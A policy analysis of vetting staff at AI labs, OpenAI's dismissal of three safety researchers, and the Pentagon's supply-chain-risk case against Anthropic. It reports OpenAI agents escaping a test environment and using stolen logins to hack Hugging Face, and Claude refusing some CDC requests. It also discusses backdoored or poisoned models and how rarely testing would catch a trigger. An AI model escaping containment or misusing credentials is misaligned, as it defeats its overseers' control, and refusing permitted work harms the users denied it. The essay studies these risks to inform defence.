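A ban by nationality is quick to apply but very inaccurate, because it does not assess individuals. It would exclude a Canadian safety researcher and admit an American whom China had recruited. It could also weaken technical safeguards by removing many of the people qualified to review training data and audit models.

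National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued about a week before the letter, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The help it lists includes "assisting with personnel vetting". The agencies could be useful because they hold information on foreign intelligence officers that a private investigator cannot buy, but a company would have to trust them to use it fairly. Anthropic might be reluctant to give the Pentagon a say over its staff while the two are in court over the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company as a supplier.

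The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased model weights, or who might reasonably gain that access. This wording suits a rule against theft, but it may not cover a contractor who writes training examples and has no access to the weights. The main US state laws are looser. Delaney and colleagues explain that California and New York require companies to describe how they manage risks and to follow their own plans, but set no minimum standard.

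### Matching the check to the access

In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose that AI companies use three levels of vetting, depending on how much damage a person could do. The government already grades its own jobs this way, and companies that handle export-controlled technology use written plans that specify who may see what.

| What the employee can do | What the company checks |
|---|---|
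| Ordinary work, as for most staff | Legal status, and whether the name is on a government list |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Also "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | Also foreign influence, foreign preference and financial weakness, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

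The contacts check is based on arms export rules. An investigator looks for regular travel to the countries concerned, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a person might pass on technology. The deepest check uses criteria from SEAD 4, the directive that governs US security clearances. According to Khawam and Schnabel, the draft SL5 security standard likewise recommends more vetting and monitoring for people with more access.

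The scheme's great strength is that most employees face only a brief check. It also judges people mostly by their contacts and conduct, and its proposers cite a provision in the arms rules under which nationality alone does not bar access. No level of vetting covers employees' political opinions unless a company also adopts the allegiance guideline from SEAD 4.

The scheme is meant to stop technology from reaching foreign countries, and this affects whom it covers. An engineer who edits post-training data may never move raw weights or disable a safeguard, so a company that followed the scheme's examples literally could give that engineer a light check. Since the scheme bases the depth of a check on potential damage, anyone who can change training data on their own should get the deepest one. The scheme also concentrates on foreign employees, but a domestic saboteur with a grievance might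 have no foreign contacts.

The contacts check could also flag many innocent people. For example, a researcher from Shanghai who calls her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens. Investigating such contacts more closely would take the company a few hours, but refusing access because of them would in effect ban people by nationality.

Some work requires an export licence even if the employee has passed vetting. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Some licence exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but none covers citizens of China, and the government's policy is to refuse them licences for arms-related data. Khawam and Schnabel suggest keeping these employees out of tests designed to get weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for other work. They also want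 companies to log staff prompts to internal models and the responses, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in any file.

### What the law lets a company ask

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, which restricts background checks by private employers. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. A spy who read the report would learn what the investigators knew. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent checks for foreign influence.

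Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. They also suggest that Congress override the state's procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Either change would make spies easier to catch but mistakes harder to correct. The loyalty boards of the 1940s also made mistakes hard to correct, because they relied on secret informants. If an intelligence agency recommended against access without giving reasons, the company could not tell whether the warning was well founded or came from a confusion over names. An independent reviewer with a clearance could read the file on the employee's behalf.

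California's Labor Code also forbids employers to control employees' political activities or affiliations, or to influence them by threatening dismissal. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court interpreted "political activity" broadly enough to include campaigning for gay rights. A company can still dismiss someone for corrupting data, whatever the motive. But if it refused access to every employee who had joined a campaign to halt AI development, it would risk a lawsuit and struggle to show that members of the campaign were more likely to be saboteurs.

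The US Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from turning away US citizens, refugees, people with asylum or recent green-card holders because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas do not have this protection, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin. Companies therefore risk releasing controlled technology if they ignore export rules and breaking discrimination law if they apply them too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 over claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

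These limits matter more because many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, and a finding that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Labs do not publish their own figures, and the foreign share of their whole staff is probably lower than among leading researchers. Even so, a company that excluded foreign researchers would lose much of its talent, some of it to China, which recruits abroad. After the China Initiative, many Chinese-American scientists said they had considered leaving the United States, though few had faced charges.

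### How vetting grows with the company

How much vetting a company must do depends more on how many people join each year than on how many it employs. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, grows by half in a year and replaces 500 who leave. It must vet 3,000 new hires. The following invented numbers show what the work might look like under a graded scheme.

| Depth of check | New staff | Hours per case | Total hours |
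|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status and lists | 2,400 | 1 | 2,400 |
| Contacts | 450 | 10 | 4,500 |
| Full investigation | 150 | 80 | 12,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | | 18,900 |

If each investigator works 1,800 hours a year, the lab would need about 11 investigators for the graded scheme, or about 133 to give everyone the full investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic together hired 55 people for counterintelligence in 2026 up to mid-November, many of whom presumably do other work, such as tracking foreign hackers. A large lab could vet its own staff under a graded scheme, but would struggle to recruit enough experienced people to investigate them all thoroughly.

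In this example, the 5% of new staff with sensitive access account for 63% of the hours, so the size of that group matters far more than the total number of new staff. A company can shrink the group by requiring a second approval for every change to training data, because most engineers could then do little damage alone.

Labs would also find it easier to supply the staff hours for vetting than to complete it quickly. A lab that waited as long as federal agencies do for a top-secret clearance would have to pay researchers to do other work for months, or lose them to a rival that did not wait. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. While being vetted, new staff could work on public data and small experimental models, as long as nothing they made went into a release without review.

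Data contractors are harder to vet because their turnover is high. If outside firms used 10,000 people to write and grade examples for the lab, and each stayed six months on average, 20,000 new people would need checking every year. Even at one hour each, these checks would take more time than all the employee checks in the table. Such a brief check would confirm a person's name but reveal little about their intentions. The lab would do better to treat everything contractors write as untrusted and spend the money on examining the data.

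Background checks don't cover AI agents, but agents can still behave like rogue insiders. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents were seeking information for a task they had been given, and no human spy was involved.

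Agents also make it harder to tell who has access. If an agent can edit training data, everyone who can give it instructions may be able to do so too, including staff who passed only the lightest check and aren't on the company's list of people with access. Each person's level of vetting should therefore depend on what the agents they instruct can do, as well as on their own permissions.

### Who vets the executives

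Executives decide what a vetting programme looks for, and they can usually exempt themselves. An executive who wanted a model to serve him personally could use the programme to remove the people most likely to object. Loyalty screening would be especially useful, because it would give him an official reason to favour employees who trusted him and dismiss those who did not.

Banerjee and Aarne think the temptation would be strongest after a sudden jump in AI capabilities, when a chief executive could use a secretly loyal model to influence politics and public opinion. They cite the frauds at Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as evidence of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. They also note that news networks and social media companies already enforce editorial policies, so even among people the distinction between a company standard and enforced loyalty is unclear.

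Loyalty screening could also defeat the rule that two people must approve a change. Suppose an executive needs one accomplice among ten possible approvers. If one employee in 100 would agree to help, the chance that at least one of the ten would do so is about 10%. If years of hiring for personal loyalty raised the share to one in ten, the chance would be about 65%. The same hiring would make the others less likely to report the request.

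Acting on a warning about a chief executive can be difficult. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that companies should give others a way to intervene when the boss will not listen.

Defenders of vetting can reply that executives already choose whom to hire, promote and dismiss. Without written criteria, they can favour loyal employees and call it a judgement about who fits in. A published standard that covers only conduct, finances and undisclosed foreign contacts would restrict executives, particularly if it applied to them too. A committee of independent directors could oversee the executives' checks, and employees who lost access could appeal to someone outside their chain of command.

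This reply is convincing for checks on facts, since an outsider can verify a debt or an undisclosed payment. It is much weaker for checks on belief, because an independent reviewer cannot easily establish whether an engineer is committed to the company's mission, so the decision would go back to the people who defined the mission. The overseers may also lack independence. Directors may owe their seats to the chief executive, and a government that asks its own job applicants about the president's agenda may not be a neutral judge of loyalty. An approval rule that no executive can waive would protect against executives better than any vetting programme, although executives would have to agree to set it up.

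### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called it a matter of trust. The researchers said it was punishment for doing their jobs, and wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

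| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information | They spoke openly about safety or worked with outside researchers |
| The rules | The policies were clear | They followed the working norms of the time, which then seemed to change |
| Effect on safety | The company has kept its safety commitments | Staff are afraid to raise concerns, and the company may retreat from a recent commitment |

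Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was its technical contact, so talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak and colleagues also deny being the source of a press leak.

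OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News, but did not say what the three had shared. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company also denied abandoning its safety commitment. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they are defending their own conduct and may not know everything the investigation found. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a rule on handling information while doing work a manager encouraged.

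Nobody has accused the three of tampering with a model, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI tested their beliefs. Their case is relevant because insider-risk teams look for employees who send sensitive material to outsiders, and a safety researcher who works with an outside evaluator may do that. If the rules are vague, managers have wide discretion over which contacts count as a breach of trust. Other employees may then avoid outside evaluators or keep quiet about a suspicious dataset.

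A company can reduce this risk by writing down what staff may share with each evaluator and recording who approved it. Managers whose decisions the researchers have criticised should not judge any alleged breach. Evaluators could also receive some information directly from the company's systems, so that no single employee has to decide how much to tell them.

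## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

A government that buys an AI model has to decide whether to trust the company that trained it, much as the company has to decide whether to trust its engineers. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, decided it could not trust Anthropic and issued two orders excluding the company's model, Claude, under two laws about tampering with government technology. One court has since struck down one order, and another court has upheld the other.

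### From contract talks to exclusion

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not at first see these limits as a security risk. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

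That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted to keep the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that those who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

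On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei three days to accept. He threatened otherwise to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors.

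The formal designations are dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### The government's case

Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that supplied most of the government's reasons. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

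Michael's evidence included the contract terms, Anthropic's comments to the press and a question one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael also said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company for permission whenever they needed an exception to its limits.

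The California order records several other remarks about Anthropic's staff, mostly about their opinions. Trump called them "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, a movement with many supporters in AI safety. Government lawyers also cited a message in which Amodei told employees that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". The press published the leaked message the day after the designations.

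During the lawsuit, the government dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might deliver a new version it had "poisoned". This is a more serious concern, because a developer really could train a hidden behaviour into a model before delivery.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it has no access to Claude once the model is running on Pentagon systems. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model's weights do not change in use, so it cannot "drift" in the way Michael's memorandum suggested. Each new version is a separate model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

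The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Before the designations, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had asked about. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic replied that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that the company had worked promptly to fix the problem.

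Anthropic also argued that Congress wrote these laws to stop hostile states and other bad actors, whereas Anthropic was an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the government could simply decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

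### The California ruling

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. It needed two because challenges under the newer of the two laws must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and gone beyond what the law allowed. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was its distrust of Anthropic, which it explained largely by citing the company's public criticism.

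Lin also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to keep supplying Claude, Michael had continued negotiating, and officials later discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for sensitive work. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating the contract. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

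Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal. A week after the ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was partly right, because the designation under the newer law was still in force.

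### The appeals ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, for good or bad reasons, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but considered them irrelevant.

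Anthropic's inability to alter a delivered model did not reassure the majority, because the company shapes every new version through training and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also concluded that Hegseth could break with the company entirely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

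Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as also requiring subversion by deceptive means. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor able to enforce limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable would be certain to manipulate its product, not merely at risk of doing so.

Henderson also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

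| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Also "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Unconstitutionally late | Adequate, because the company could respond afterwards |
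| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The two courts applied different definitions, and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The newer law says "any person" where the older one says "an adversary," which gives some support to Katsas's reading of the newer law. But the courts still disagree about why the government acted, and that disagreement doesn't depend on the wording of either law.

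On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in the petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

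### Conduct, capability or opinion

The government's reasons concerned what Anthropic could do, what it had done and what it had said. Every AI developer can train unwanted behaviour into a model, so the government's distrust of Anthropic in particular must rest on the company's actions or statements.

Refusing a contract term is conduct, and it is good evidence that a supplier will openly refuse some work but poor evidence of sabotage. A company that planned to poison its models would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet, as Benedict Arnold swore the loyalty oath of 1778. Public criticism is even weaker evidence of sabotage, because it draws attention to the company.

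Vetting a supplier also differs from vetting a person. A judgement about Anthropic's leaders reveals little about any one of its engineers, and any company that replaces it will have insiders too. The 18-month clearance process was a better basis for judging the company than a dispute over contract terms, though clearance does not show what is in a model's training data.

A supplier is more dangerous than a single employee in one respect. Requiring two people to approve each change can stop a rogue engineer, but it does not protect a customer from the supplier's own policy, because both approvers work for the supplier. For that, the customer needs checks that the supplier does not control.

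Mistakes also do more damage when the government vets a company instead of a person. If a security officer wrongly fails an engineer, one person loses access. Anthropic estimated that the original measures, including Hegseth's ban on contractors, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 corporate customers contacted it with worries about dealing with the company. But there are only a few frontier labs, so the government could examine each one far more closely than an agency can examine each of thousands of employees.

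### What technical safeguards could settle

The Pentagon could protect itself by holding a fixed copy of a model, having independent experts test it, and buying from several suppliers. The following comparison is analysis that goes beyond the arguments reported from the two cases.

| Worry | Fixed copy held by the customer | Independent testing | Several suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier shuts the model down during an operation | Prevents it | No help | Provide a backup |
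| Someone alters the model after delivery | A hash check reveals it | Useful if someone alters it before testing | Provide a backup |
| The supplier stops selling new versions | Buys time | No help | Provide an alternative |
| The model openly refuses some tasks | No help | Finds most refusals | Useful if another model accepts the tasks |
| The supplier has trained in a hidden behaviour | Preserves the behaviour | May miss it | Useful only for comparing answers |

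A fixed copy almost completely addresses Michael's original fear, and the Pentagon already had most of this protection. A hash check would also prove that the copy in use is the one the testers approved. It would catch tampering by an insider at the cloud provider, which neither Anthropic's promises nor excluding the company would prevent.

The majority's point about amber still holds, because a military that never upgraded would fall behind. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. It could keep using the old one while testers examined the new one and compared the two on the same tasks. Some differences would be intended improvements, so people would have to check which of the others were suspicious.

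Testing works well for finding refusals that occur fairly often. If a model refuses 1% of one kind of request, testing it on 300 varied requests of that kind has about a 95% chance of producing at least one refusal. Anthropic trains Claude to follow general principles as well as specific bans, so even an honest supplier could not list every refusal in advance. The Pentagon could ask for a version without the refusals it found, or give those tasks to another model.

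Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one request in a million, 10,000 test requests have about a 1% chance of including it, but 10 million real requests would include it about ten times. The Pentagon's tests use prompts that imitate its real work, so they would probably miss an obscure trigger. Anthropic's evidence about testing therefore does not fully rebut the government's later argument. An audit of the model's internals and training records might find more, but the supplier would have to provide access.

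Buying from several suppliers is most useful against a shutdown or a contract dispute. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors". If so, it could have moved the disputed work to one of them, although it would still have had to deal with contractors that had built Claude into their own products. Switching takes time, and the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, so a second supplier is a good backup only if its model is already tested and installed.

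More suppliers can also increase the danger from hidden behaviour. Suppose each of three models independently has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. If the Pentagon uses them for different tasks, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 3%. If it gives all three the same task and accepts the majority's answer, the chance that two or more are compromised falls to about one in 3,400. But majority voting costs three times as much and works best for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a piece of code is safe. The models may also share flaws, in which case their risks would not be independent.

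Excluding Anthropic leaves the Pentagon with one fewer independent model for such comparisons. If Henderson is right about the pressure on the next supplier, the remaining companies will be those most willing to accept the government's terms. Their models may refuse fewer orders, but a company's willingness to accept those terms is not evidence that nobody has tampered with its models' training.
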